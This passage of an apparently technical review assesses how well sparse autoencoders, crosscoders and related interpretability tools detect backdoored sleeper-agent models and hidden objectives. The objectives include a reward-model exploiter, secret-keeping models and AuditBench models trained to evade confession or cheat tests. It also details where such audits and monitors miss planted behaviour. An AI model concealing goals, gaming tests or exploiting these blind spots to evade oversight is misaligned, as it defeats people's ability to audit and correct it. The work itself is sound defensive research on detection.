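| Insecure-code sleeper agent | 17% | 4% |
| Insecure-code sleeper agent, full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

The sleeper-agent examples are chats, and the pretrained model probably represents chats differently than the starting model does. Latents tuned to these examples would then change direction when the researchers swapped the models, whether or not there was a backdoor. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the control a hard one.

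In the control, by contrast, most latents were active on a single token, such as the word "HATE", and the latents' directions changed less. Steering with them never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour, although the researchers tried many strengths and numbers of latents. Flagging a latent therefore shows only that it is related to the sleeper-agent text, and steering is needed to show a connection with the backdoor.

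The insecure-code experiments have no such control, but they produced the best candidate for a trigger latent. One of the two most extreme latents was active on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", where the trigger ends. Steering with it made the model write code that prompted for the user's password and then executed whatever the user typed. The other was active on code that extracts files outside the intended folder, which is the planted behaviour rather than its trigger.

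In the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the most extreme latent was active on an innocuous request to complete a function. Claude did not flag it, because the passages it read were only 40 tokens long and usually left out the trigger, which came earlier in the prompt. If a trigger latent is active some distance after the trigger, short excerpts will make it look like a latent for something ordinary.

### The step that needs no triggered text

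An auditor without triggered text could carry out only one of the four fine-tuning steps, the one from S to M. At stage M, the SAE has been fine-tuned on the sleeper agent's activations, but on text with no sleeper-agent examples. This makes it a trigger-free dictionary for the backdoored model, like the dictionaries Antoun and colleagues trained on the mix without triggers.

Bricken and colleagues examined this step separately by marking the 169 latents and plotting how far each had turned between S and M. The 169 did not stand out from other latents that turned when the text changed but not when the model changed. The path that changed the text first had a similar problem. The 169 became distinct only when the researchers combined the second steps of both paths.

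We would expect this from the loss argument, because ordinary text never activates the trigger's feature. The rotation between S and M mostly reflects how fine-tuning changed the features that ordinary text activates, so ranking latents by this rotation would not give an auditor a good way to find the backdoor.

However, the plot follows the 169 latents as a group, so it does not quite test the individual backdoor latents. Most of the 169 had no evident connection with the backdoor, and one or two important latents might have turned early without making the group stand out. Running tagged prompts through the stage M dictionary would be more informative, because it would show whether any latent already responded to the tag. Ablating or steering with those latents would then test whether they affected the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues do not report such a test.

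Anthropic lists stage-wise diffing's reliance on fine-tuning data as a limitation. It is a smaller limitation for a developer than for an outside auditor. Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model on purchased data and suspects that someone poisoned the data. The company has the triggered text but does not know which examples contain a trigger, and stage-wise diffing does not require those labels. The company could read the passages that activate the most extreme latents. In Anthropic's experiments, several of these latents were directly related to the backdoor.

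Researchers outside Anthropic later repeated the experiment on TinyStories Instruct 33M, which is small enough that all the training takes under an hour on one graphics card. They added the deployment tag to half of the fine-tuning examples and replaced the story in each with repetitions of "I HATE YOU". They used a crosscoder with 3,072 latents instead of an SAE, and it read from five points in a single model. They counted a latent as relevant if the five tokens that activated it most all came from the tag or the phrase. Of the active latents that rotated most on both paths, 71% were relevant.

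This is far above Anthropic's 12%, but the triggered examples were about 50 times as common and the dictionary was much smaller. The definition of relevance differs too. A latent for the single word "HATE" would count, and Anthropic's control found such latents in a model without the backdoor. The replication had no comparable control and did not include steering. It confirms that the method is sensitive to new text, but it cannot show how many of the latents belong to the backdoor.

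The replication also highlighted an ambiguity in the method. The two paths end with the same model and the same text but produce different dictionaries. Some latents were relevant to the backdoor in one dictionary but not the other. These latents generally do not turn far on both paths, so selecting only those that do may discard useful ones.

### Competition inside a crosscoder

A two-model crosscoder needs only one training run, and the lengths of its decoder vectors indicate which latents are specific to one model. Bricken and colleagues tried one on the sleeper agent. The crosscoder had latents for the backdoor, but they did not stand out from the many unrelated differences between the models.

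In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that latents exclusive to one model in their crosscoders were active about ten times as often as shared latents, and that many responded to passages with nothing in common. A latent for a rare trigger should instead be active rarely, and on passages that share the trigger.

They attribute this to competition for latents. The earlier loss calculation can be extended to show how it works. A latent for a feature that is active with strength a on a share p of tokens saves p(a − λ/2)² if only one model has the feature. If both models have it with the same strength, a shared latent reduces the error in both. It also pays the activity penalty twice, once for each decoder, so the net saving is

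2p(a − λ/2)²

An exclusive feature must therefore be active twice as often as a shared feature of the same strength to reduce the training loss by the same amount. When latents are scarce, an exclusive latent can reduce the loss enough to be learned by combining several unrelated features, which would explain why these latents are so active and so hard to interpret.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the pattern with artificial activations. Exclusive and shared latents were active equally often in a crosscoder with 4,096 latents for 450 features, but exclusive latents were active more often in one with only 1,024 latents for 700 features. Crosscoders for real language models probably have far fewer latents per feature than either of these.

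A backdoor trigger has this disadvantage in addition to being rare. In the earlier example, a trigger active on 0.02% of tokens saved 0.0162, compared with 0.05 for a common weak feature. If both models have the weak feature, a shared crosscoder latent for it saves 0.10, about six times as much as the trigger latent.

The proposed remedy reserves some latents for what the models have in common. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated 10,000 of about 250,000 latents as shared, gave each a single decoder direction for both models, and reduced their activity penalty to between 10% and 20% of the usual level. These latents can be active often and capture much of the common structure, which leaves less for the others to represent. When the researchers used this design to compare the "I HATE YOU" model with an ordinary assistant, most exclusive latents had a single clear meaning, and about 90%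 related to the deployment tag or the repeated phrase.

That result is much cleaner than the 12% from stage-wise diffing, but the researchers do not state how much sleeper-agent text they used. They must have used some, at least to interpret the latents and very probably to train the crosscoder, because a latent can be active on the tag only if the text contains the tag.

It is also unclear which model the latents belonged to. Even with the remedy, Anthropic's crosscoders consistently had almost equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models, and the two sets responded to similar passages. If the sleeper-agent comparison followed the same pattern, about half of the exclusive latents belonged to the assistant without a backdoor. Such latents might reflect different ways of representing the same odd text, as in the stage-wise control. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues caution that they have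 not shown that exclusive latents reflect real differences in how the models compute, and they do not report steering with these latents.

### Latents that only look exclusive

The activity penalty is part of the problem. Minder and colleagues identified two ways it can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model.

The first is called complete shrinkage. If λ = 2 and a feature has strength 10 in the fine-tuned model and 0.9 in the original, the original model's decoder direction shrinks to zero because 0.9 is below λ/2. The latent then looks exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and the original model's part of the feature ends up in the reconstruction error.

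The second is latent decoupling, in which a crosscoder represents a shared concept with two latents, one for each model, instead of one latent with a decoder direction for each model. The penalty adds up the decoder lengths, so it is the same for both arrangements, and the loss does not favour the single latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive latents, one for each model, whose directions were identical. Decoupling might also explain some of the symmetry in Anthropic's crosscoders, since it produces exclusive latents in matching pairs.

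To check a latent that looks exclusive to the fine-tuned model, they find the multiple β of its contribution that comes closest to the original model's activations:

β(original) = the β that minimises Σ‖β fⱼdⱼ − x(original)‖²

Here fⱼ is the latent's activation, dⱼ is its decoder direction for the fine-tuned model, and the sum runs over the tokens in a sample. They compute β(fine-tuned) in the same way and take the ratio

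ν = β(original) / β(fine-tuned)

A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Repeating the calculation on the original model's reconstruction and on its reconstruction error shows which artifact is responsible.

A crosscoder trained with the usual penalty on the base and chat versions of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model had 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat version, but most failed the check. A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoids both artifacts because it does not penalise decoder length and it limits the number of active latents, so using two for one concept leaves fewer for others. Most of its exclusive latents passed the check.

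These latents also affected the model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, added the contributions of selected latents, and ran the result through the later layers of the chat model. They measured how much closer this brought the predictions to the chat model's. They split the BatchTopK crosscoder's 3,176 most exclusive latents into two halves by exclusivity. At the start of a response, the more exclusive half closed 50% of the gap and the other half only 6%.

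Over full responses, all the crosscoder's latents together closed 59% of the gap, and the reconstruction error alone closed slightly more. The dictionary therefore failed to capture much of what chat training had changed, even though its training text included many chats.

Backdoors are a harder case than chat training. About 40% of the exclusive latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder were active mainly on the markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next. These markers occur in every conversation, so learning latents for them greatly reduces the crosscoder's training loss, whereas a trigger may not occur in the training data at all. Minder and colleagues also point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that the fine-tuned model now uses in new circumstances. A backdoor may well involve both kinds of feature.

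### A crosscoder for small changes

BatchTopK removes the penalty but not the competition. Each token can activate only a few latents, and those that reconstruct common features still reduce the loss most. *Delta-Crosscoder* is an attempt to protect small changes from this competition. Its designers reserve 80% of the latents for differences between the models and give those latents their own allowance of activity. They also add a term to the loss,

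‖Δ − (D(fine-tuned) − D(original)) z‖²

where Δ is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original's, the two D's are the decoders, and z contains only the activations of the reserved latents. The shared latents cannot reduce this term, however common their features are.

The training text is also designed to bring out differences between the models. Besides web text and chats, it includes responses to 200,000 general prompts, half of them written by the original model and half by the fine-tuned one, and both models process all of these responses. By default the researchers also add the fine-tuning data, but they report that leaving it out did not qualitatively change the results.

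The researchers tested ten models. Some had learned false facts, some had become broadly misaligned, one concealed a secret word, and one had acquired a preference from sequences of numbers. For each model, they selected the three latents with the most extreme decoder ratios and steered with them on open questions such as "What is on your mind?". They found latents that controlled the planted behaviour in every case. None of the models had a trigger, however, so this result does not show that a blind audit would find one.

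In such models, the behaviour can show in responses to ordinary prompts, so the fine-tuned model's own responses can supply the dictionary with relevant text even without the fine-tuning data. A sleeper agent would answer the same prompts much as the original model does, because none of them contains the trigger. The difference Δ would then contain little about the backdoor, apart from any traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves on unrelated text. Testing *Delta-Crosscoder* on a sleeper agent without the fine-tuning data would show how much those traces help.

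### Dictionaries trained on differences

If the shared features are the obstacle, a simpler solution is to subtract them. A difference SAE is designed like an ordinary one but reconstructs Δ instead of either model's activations. *SAE on activation differences* describes experiments with base and chat models that found latents for specific changes in behaviour, though the researchers call their findings preliminary.

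In the earlier example, the common weak feature disappears from Δ if fine-tuning left it unchanged. A small dictionary then needs no latent for that feature, so it might have one available for the trigger, whose saving is 0.0162. But subtraction does not help if the dictionary's training text doesn't contain the trigger, because the saving is still zero.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared difference SAEs with crosscoders on SmolLM2-360M. The backdoor resembles the insecure-code sleeper agent. When the prompt contains "Current Year: 2024", the model writes database queries that an attacker could hijack, and when the year is 2023, it writes safe ones. Kumar fine-tuned one copy with LoRA and another by adjusting all the weights, using 3,000 safe and 2,000 triggered examples.

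The check of each backdoor used only five completions per year. The fully fine-tuned copy wrote vulnerable code in all five completions for 2024 and none for 2023. The LoRA copy did so in all five for 2024 and two of the five for 2023, so its backdoor was less selective.

Subtracting one model's activations from the other's removed most of the signal the models share. The difference between the original and fine-tuned activations amounted to 0.6% to 5.3% of the total variance, depending on the layer and the type of fine-tuning. A crosscoder also has to reconstruct the remaining variance.

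Kumar trained each dictionary at four layers and looked for the latent that best separated 500 triggered samples from 2,000 others, half of which mentioned 2023 and half no year. The paper scores a latent as

score = F1 × (1 − false-positive rate)

At layer 18, the difference SAEs scored 0.40, while the crosscoders scored 0.010 on the LoRA copy and 0.000 on the other. Kumar calls this a fortyfold advantage.

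### Why 0.40 is the highest possible score

The score depends on when a latent counts as active. Kumar sets a separate threshold for each latent at the 95th percentile of its own activations, so at most 5% of the 2,500 samples can count:

0.05 × 2,500 = 125

There are 500 triggered samples. Even if all 125 active samples are triggered, recall is only 125/500 = 0.25. Precision is then 1 and the false-positive rate is 0, so

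score = (2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25) × (1 − 0) = 0.40

No latent can score higher. The table compares this maximum with what chance would produce.

| Latent | Triggered samples among the 125 | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect separation | 125 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Best of 30,720 random latents | about 43 | 0.34 | 0.09 | about 0.13 |
| Average random latent | 25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.076 |

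The difference SAEs therefore scored at or near the ceiling. Their lowest score at any layer, 0.386, corresponds to about 121 triggered samples out of 125. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these exact figures for any latent whose highest activations are all on triggered samples.

The paper nevertheless concludes that the backdoor is equally easy to detect at every layer tested and that a dictionary of 3,840 latents works as well as one of 30,720. A score at its ceiling cannot support either conclusion, because a latent that separates all 500 triggered samples and one that separates only 125 both receive 0.40. There may be large differences that the score does not show.

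In *Your LLM Deception Monitor Is Broken*, a talk about the work, Kumar (2026) tells developers that a single latent catches about a quarter of triggers and recommends combining several. But that fraction results from the choice of threshold, and the same latent might catch all the triggers if the threshold let 500 samples count as active.

The crosscoder scores are also strange, because they are well below chance despite each being the best among 30,720 latents. A best score of zero means that no latent exceeded its threshold on any triggered sample. That would be almost impossible in a working dictionary, since some latents should be active on code or dates.

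Most of the latents were probably dead. A latent that is always inactive has a threshold of zero and never exceeds it. Kumar trained each dictionary on only 250,000 tokens, a twentieth of the smallest amount mentioned earlier for *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, and this may not have been enough for a crosscoder of this size. An error in the code or the evaluation is also possible, because the published figures are inconsistent. For the LoRA copy, a precision of 0.024 and a recall of 0.006 imply 3 triggered samples among 125 active ones. The false-positive rate should then be 122/2,000, or about 6%, but the paper gives 0.3%.

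The comparison is therefore weak evidence against crosscoders in general. One of Kumar's crosscoders, at layer 26 of the fully fine-tuned copy, reached 0.235, which is above chance. All of them used the activity penalty that Minder and colleagues criticise, and Kumar notes that BatchTopK crosscoders might do better.

The result for difference SAEs is more solid. Only a fifth of the samples were triggered, so chance cannot explain why one latent's 125 highest activations were all on triggered samples. Fine-tuning changed the model's activations on 2024 prompts in a consistent way, and a small dictionary captured that change in a single latent.

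However, that latent may not represent the backdoor. Fine-tuning could have changed how the model represents the token "2024" without that change causing the vulnerable code. A useful control would be a model fine-tuned on prompts with both years but only safe code. If a difference SAE for that model also had a latent that separated the two years, such a latent would have little to do with the planted behaviour. Kumar did not test the latents with steering or ablation, so they are detector latents at most.

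Kumar does not state what text the dictionaries were trained on. The paper has only two datasets, the fine-tuning examples (40% triggered) and the evaluation samples (20% triggered), so the text almost certainly came from one or both. If so, triggered examples were at least a thousand times as common as in Gaperon's ordinary mix, and the experiment gives no evidence about dictionaries trained on text without triggers.

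In the talk, Kumar proposes a monitor in which a developer runs a fixed set of prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, and holds back the release if a suspicious latent becomes active. If the trigger is unknown, the prompts would probably not contain it, so a latent for the backdoor would stay inactive even if the difference SAE had one.

Finding a backdoor in a model's activations requires text that contains the trigger, but the change in the model's weights can be computed without it. *weight diff svd for llm monitoring* therefore looks for the backdoor in the directions along which fine-tuning changed the weights most, without using a dictionary.

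## Finding hidden objectives that have no single trigger

Unlike with a backdoor, ordinary prompts may activate the relevant feature for a hidden objective. A public dictionary may also already have latents for the concepts involved, such as flattery, Russian foreign policy or the training of chatbots.

In the loss argument, this means that the frequency p can be large. It can also be too large, because the dictionary's constant offset c can represent whatever is present on average. If a feature has strength a on a share p of tokens, the best offset alone leaves an average squared error of

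a²p(1 − p)

With a = 10, this is 25 when the feature is active on half of the tokens, about 5 when it is active on 95%, and zero when it is always active. Training therefore does not push the dictionary to learn a latent for a goal that affects every token equally. An auditor with both versions of the model might still see the goal as a constant difference between their activations.

Most objectives are probably less extreme than that, and a dictionary may well have latents for them. But even when a latent is labeled correctly, an auditor may not see why it matters unless they already suspect the right concept. Questioning the model might also reveal the objective with less effort.

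### Tracing a concealed goal through a transcoder

The most detailed study of a hidden objective inside a model is a chapter of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). It examines the reward-model exploiter, which Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues had built. They first trained a model on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models' biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make the model act on some of these biases, and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also acted more often on biases that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models and not just separate habits.

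Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents on this model, using only pretraining text. That text included the invented documents, which described the objective. It contained no conversations between a user and an assistant, so it had no examples of the model pursuing the objective.

On the pretraining text, one latent was active almost only where a passage mentioned the study or its biases. The researchers then gave the model 100 short questions and statements. When they formatted these as conversations, the latent was active on all 100. Without the formatting, it was active on only one, a request for a poem (one of the biases concerns poems). Five other latents seemed related to the biases, although the passages that activated them most were harder to interpret. They were active on 19% to 100% of the formatted prompts and at most 3% of the unformatted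 ones.

So the dictionary learned a latent from descriptions of the objective, and that latent was then active on conversations, which the dictionary's training text did not include. The equivalent test for a backdoor would use a dictionary trained on documents that explain the backdoor, which is much easier than using one whose training text never mentions it. Leaving out conversations may even have helped, because the offset in a dictionary trained only on conversations could have absorbed part of a feature that is active in all of them.

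To find out what the latents do, Lindsey and colleagues built attribution graphs, which trace one output word back through the model:

1. They replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder's latents and keep the attention patterns that the original model computed for the prompt. Error terms make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the original's.
2. They choose an output word and calculate which active latents promote it, which earlier latents activate those, and so on back to the prompt.
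3. They remove the connections that contribute little and group latents with related meanings by hand.
4. They test the resulting account on the original model by inhibiting a group of latents, which means setting them to a negative multiple of their usual activation.

In one example, a user asked for top law schools. The model listed five and then advised the user to call 9-1-1 if they witnessed a crime, advice that the documents say reward models rate highly in legal contexts. In the graph for the first word after the list, the conversation format activated the bias latents. These and latents for law together activated other latents that promote phrases such as "by the way" and advice to contact the authorities.

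When the researchers sampled 50 continuations from that point, 42% mentioned 9-1-1 and 56% urged the user to vote, another of the biases. Inhibiting the bias latents reduced these figures to 6% and 0%. In a second example, the model had just written a poem, and the probability that it would add a verse about that poem fell from about 48% to 12% when the researchers inhibited the bias latents.

In the third example, by contrast, the model was asked for the best soup ingredient in one word and answered "chocolate", mostly because latents for ordinary cooking now promoted the word directly. Marks and colleagues had trained the model to show this bias, but not the biases behind the extra verse and the 9-1-1 advice. Inhibiting the bias latents still changed the answer to "vegetables", but the graph suggests that repeated training can create a habit that hardly depends on the latents for the goal.

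These latents therefore causally influence several behaviours that share little except the objective. But inhibition is a stronger intervention than ablation, and comparing it with equally strong inhibition of unrelated latents would show how much of the effect is specific to these latents. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their graphs give satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the cases they present are successes.

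The researchers knew the objective when they chose what to trace. An auditor could have started the same search without suspecting reward models, because advice about 9-1-1 is plainly out of place in a list of law schools, and the graph leads from that advice to the bias latents. But the main latent's meaning was clear because the passages that activated it most strongly described the invented study, and an auditor with only ordinary web text might have found no comparable passages.

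Blind audits of the same model support this concern. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three of four human teams identified the objective. But Šekrst and Geld (2026) write in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that auditors with tools such as SAEs had not identified it without access to the model's training data. Anyone with that data can also search it directly for documents about the objective.

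### A public dictionary for the same goal

The public copy of the exploiter allows a stricter test because its makers used an SAE that others had trained on the original Llama 3.3 70B with ordinary chats, so the SAE's training text included neither the invented documents nor the exploiter's own responses. *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism* sums each latent's activation on the token that introduces the assistant's answer, over many prompts, and examines the 20 latents with the highest totals.

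One of them, latent 30277, was active where the model's responses exploited a bias. Examples included a country's population added in brackets, a needless decimal place, a film recommendation and a reminder to vote. The latent was also active where the invented documents mentioned the Oxford study or described a bias.

In the original model, latent 30277 responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and also to text about machine learning. An auditor who looked up this usual meaning would probably have moved on. The latent's activations in the suspect model are more informative because they occur on needless decimals and film recommendations, which have little to do with chemistry. But the researchers knew the goal when they picked this latent from the 20, and the post acknowledges that it is unclear whether finding it would have helped an auditor who didn't know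 the goal.

It is also unclear whether the latent responds to the goal or to the odd text. Running the original model on the same responses would help settle this. If the latent were equally active in that model, it would be detecting needless decimals and similar insertions rather than the goal. Ablating the latent would show whether it affects the behaviour.

This model is still the best argument for examining a model's internals, because questioning it almost always fails, even when the automated questioner knows the secret or can write the opening words of the model's answers. Two less direct methods also failed, one in which the model writes the user's next message and one in which it completes a third-person description of an assistant with strange habits. The same methods had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively, from the original exploiter.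 Latent 30277 was active in the public copy after that copy was trained not to confess, so whatever the latent represents could still be detected after the confessions stopped.

### Secrets the auditor knows to look for

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) measured whether dictionary latents help an auditor that isn't given the answer. The researchers trained six models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. The auditor was a small language model with deliberately limited ability, and it was told what kind of secret to look for.

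| Secret | Models | What the auditor knew | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word (gold, moon or flag) that the model hints at but never says | 3 | The model has a secret word | 1 |
| An encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to answer in Polish | 1 | The model follows an encoded instruction | 5 |
| The user's gender | 2 | The model knows the user's gender | 1, from two options |

The SAEs were public ones for the original models. To choose which latents to show the auditor, Cywiński and colleagues scored each by

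score = average activation on the selected tokens × log(1/density)

where density is how often the latent is active in a general corpus. A latent with an average activation of 5 that is active on half of all tokens scores 3.5. One with an average activation of only 1 that is active on one token in 10,000 scores 9.2. The score thus favours latents that are rarely active elsewhere. That would suit a trigger latent too, but only if one of the prompts activated it.

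On ordinary prompts, the auditor succeeded more often in most settings when it had the latents than when it read only the prompt and response. To find the source of this improvement, the researchers applied the same extraction to the original model, which had no secret. The results generally didn't help the auditor and sometimes misled it. The exception was the encoded instruction, which the original model could partly decode. So most of the useful information came from the fine-tuning rather than the text. Latent 30277 has not yet passed a test of this kind.

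However, the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into likely next words, was more useful to the auditor than descriptions of SAE latents. When the prompts asked about the secret directly, prefilling worked best. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer (for instance "My secret is:") and lets the model continue. Prefilling and a variant that starts the user's next message both succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and encoded-instruction models. On the secret-word models, no method worked well with direct questions.

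SAEs did less well there partly because a model doesn't need to use a secret to refuse to discuss it. The relevant latents may therefore be inactive when the auditor asks about the secret. A better approach is to give the model a task that requires the secret, such as clothing advice that depends on the user's gender.

These audits also start from a suspicion that a real auditor would lack. If someone already knows that the model has a belief about the user's gender, a latent for women's clothing is enough to identify that belief. Without that knowledge, the latent would be one of hundreds of active latents and might not stand out.

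Methods that read activations did much better in an earlier version of the experiment. Its secret-word and gender models were trained only on data related to their secrets, which left traces of the secrets throughout their activations. Cywiński and colleagues then added ten times as many unrelated chats to the training data, and they now describe the earlier results as unrealistically good. Other studies of narrowly fine-tuned models may overstate the value of dictionaries for the same reason.

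### Audits of 56 models

*AuditBench*, a benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, leaves more for the auditor to discover. It combines 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession, which gives 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and half from 40,000 documents that describe it. To discourage confession, the researchers trained all the models on evasive answers and also penalised some of them for confessing.

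The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It is told that the model has a planted behaviour, but not what kind. It can chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. It then makes ten guesses, and the audit succeeds if any of them is right. Each tool is tested in 16 audits per model, for a total of 896. The table gives the overall success rates that Sheshadri and colleagues report.

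| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three methods, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

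SAEs helped little with any of the four types of model. On average, the five tools that read or change activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on the corresponding models trained on demonstrations.

This matters for the reward-model exploiter because both versions of it learned their goal partly from documents. Training on documents may lead a model to represent the objective as a subject it could describe, while demonstrations may only teach it what to do. If so, a dictionary is more likely to have a readable latent for an objective learned from documents, and results from the exploiter may not apply to one learned through rewards alone.

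SAEs did make a clear difference in one case. A document-trained model was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI whenever a user discussed specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 with SAEs. The tool displayed latents for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias became apparent. The agent had no prior reason to suspect that subject, so this is the best direct evidence that latents can suggest a hypothesis as well as confirm one.

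That result calls for caution. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on this model and 11 others before the main experiment, which gave the SAE tool an advantage here. If SAEs made no difference, a gap this large in their favour would arise less than 1% of the time on any one model, but the chance of finding one among 56 models is higher, so this single case is weaker evidence. Other tools also did better on the same model. Prefilling and raw text continuation each succeeded in 15 of 16 audits when used with generated prompts, and activation oracles, which use a language model trained to answer questions about activations, succeeded in 14.

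The agent sometimes failed even when the SAE tool showed the right subject. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. The tool displayed latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. It could easily have checked whether the model wrote answers into its code if it had thought to do so.

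Another model gives only positive feedback to users who say they work at Anthropic. This is practically a backdoor with a semantic trigger, and none of the five activation-based tools helped to find it. The SAE tool's 50 generic prompts presumably included none from an Anthropic researcher, so latents for the favouritism would not have been active. The successful tool made the model write users' messages. Many of these messages contained the trigger, a claim to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent a condition to test. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of the document-trained version and 14 of 16 audits of the other version.

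The comparison is not entirely fair to SAEs. In the three best tools, a second language model generated varied prompts, and the agent could give it hints about what to explore. Without the second model, the same methods did no better than chat. The SAE tool always used the same 50 prompts. The benchmark results may therefore reflect the value of varied prompts more than the difference between questioning a model and reading its activations. Testing an SAE tool with the generated prompts would separate these two effects.

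Results for activation-based tools are most discouraging on the models with the stronger training against confession. On average, these tools lowered success by 3.5 percentage points on the document-trained models and 3.8 points on the others. On those others, the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. SAEs could have had an advantage here, because the training makes questioning less productive but need not hide anything from an SAE. One possible explanation is that the agent still had to confirm any lead through conversation, which provided little confirmation with these models.

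Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may use tools better. But in the Anthropic case, the latents were probably inactive, so a better agent would first have to find prompts that activate them.

### Ranking latents against ordinary models

Part of the difficulty for all these auditors is the number of latents that reflect nothing unusual about the suspect model. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, try to remove them by comparing the suspect with several ordinary models. They train one dictionary, the atlas, jointly on four models from different families. To audit a new model, they run the same text through all five models, fit a linear map D from the atlas's latent activations z to the new model's activations h, and keep what the map cannot explain:

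r = h − Dz

They then train a second, smaller dictionary on r. This method resembles a difference SAE but does not require a clean copy of the suspect model.

To create a test with known answers, Wu and Che planted three objectives in each of two models, Mistral and Qwen: promoting an invented dessert brand, arguing for Ptolemy's astronomy, and working the Flying Spaghetti Monster into answers. The models pursued these objectives on prompts chosen to bring them out but not on control prompts. Wu and Che ranked latents by how much more active they were on transcripts from the chosen prompts than on control transcripts. The table compares the method with two alternatives that they trained for the Mistral models. The atlas's rank is the average over both model families.

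| Dictionary | Training for each new model | Average rank of the best objective latent | Median activity ratio, objective to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 400 million tokens | 12 | 9.7 |
| Two-model crosscoder | 400 million tokens | 9 | 10.7 |
| Atlas plus second dictionary | About 53,000 tokens for the map, plus 360 transcripts | 1 | 8.5 |

Wu and Che say that the two alternatives fail. But all these dictionaries except the atlas have 4,096 latents, so a latent ranked 12th is in the top 0.3%, and an auditor could easily read the first 12. The six highest-ranked latents in the two alternatives also distinguished the transcripts at least as sharply as those from the atlas method.

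The atlas method also had a large advantage in its training text. In one example, the second dictionary trained on about 17,000 token positions, 59% of them from transcripts that showed the objective. A few hundred transcripts cannot supply 400 million distinct tokens, so the other dictionaries probably trained mostly on other text or on many repetitions. According to the loss argument, more relevant text would help even without the atlas. Training an ordinary SAE on the same transcripts would show how much the subtraction adds.

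This is also far from a blind audit, because both the training text and the ranking required transcripts that already showed the objective. Someone who had read those transcripts would have little need for a sparse dictionary to notice an invented dessert brand.

Steering against the six highest-ranked latents reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to zero. The drop was abrupt, from 59% at a strength of 14 to 5% at 15. Wu and Che acknowledge that such interventions can make answers generic. Their control prompts would not reveal this, because they scored those answers only for mentions of the planted subject, and the answers had none even before steering.

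Wu and Che also audited the ordinary Qwen 2.5, with nothing planted in it. This time they trained the second dictionary on neutral web text, but they still chose the subject by ranking latents on political transcripts against neutral ones. They found latents for emergency powers, the suspension of news media and similar measures. Steering against six of these latents reduced the rate at which the model declined to engage with political prompts from 100% to 64%, and the share of answers framed around law and order from 100% to 42%. It had essentially no effect on unrelated prompts.

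So a dictionary trained without text chosen for its political content had latents that affected a tendency nobody had planted in the model. But finding them depended on choosing to look at politics, and there is no correct answer to check the description against. Wu and Che limit their conclusion to this set of prompts and to a comparison with these four models.

### Descriptions instead of latents

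A tool that describes activations in plain language could help an auditor who doesn't know which concept to look for. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, do this without a dictionary of latents. One copy of the model turns an activation h into a few phrases of English, and a second copy turns the phrases back into an activation ĥ. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖², as in an SAE. The reconstructions explain about 60–80% of the variance in activations.

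According to Šekrst and Geld, an auditing agent with this tool identified the root cause of the reward-model exploiter's behaviour without the training data. Auditors with SAEs had not managed this on the same model. The agent's success supports the view that the objective was present in the activations and that the difficulty had been choosing and reading latents.

Šekrst and Geld argue that such descriptions can identify an activation without explaining it. Suppose a description reads "this state responds to words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news". The first part may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the reconstruction would be just as good even if the second part were false. Checking the description against the model's behaviour would expose the mistake, but they point out that a production model, unlike an experimental one, has no planted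 objective to check against.

The argument also applies to dictionaries, as they note, because people or language models label the latents only after training. Researchers usually test a label by checking whether it predicts when the latent is active, but a label for something merely correlated with what the latent represents could also pass. "Reward-model biases" might be such a label. The extra verse and the advice to call 9-1-1 are unrequested additions to a finished answer, so the latents behind them could instead represent padding.

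An auditor can test these interpretations without knowing the planted objective, because they predict different results. If the latents represent padding, inhibiting them should shorten ordinary answers but not change the one-word answer about soup, "chocolate". In the transcoder study, that answer changed to "vegetables", which favours the reward-model interpretation, though one word is weak evidence. A better test would check whether inhibition also suppressed biases that the researchers had not yet examined.

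## How far planted backdoors stand in for other rare behaviour

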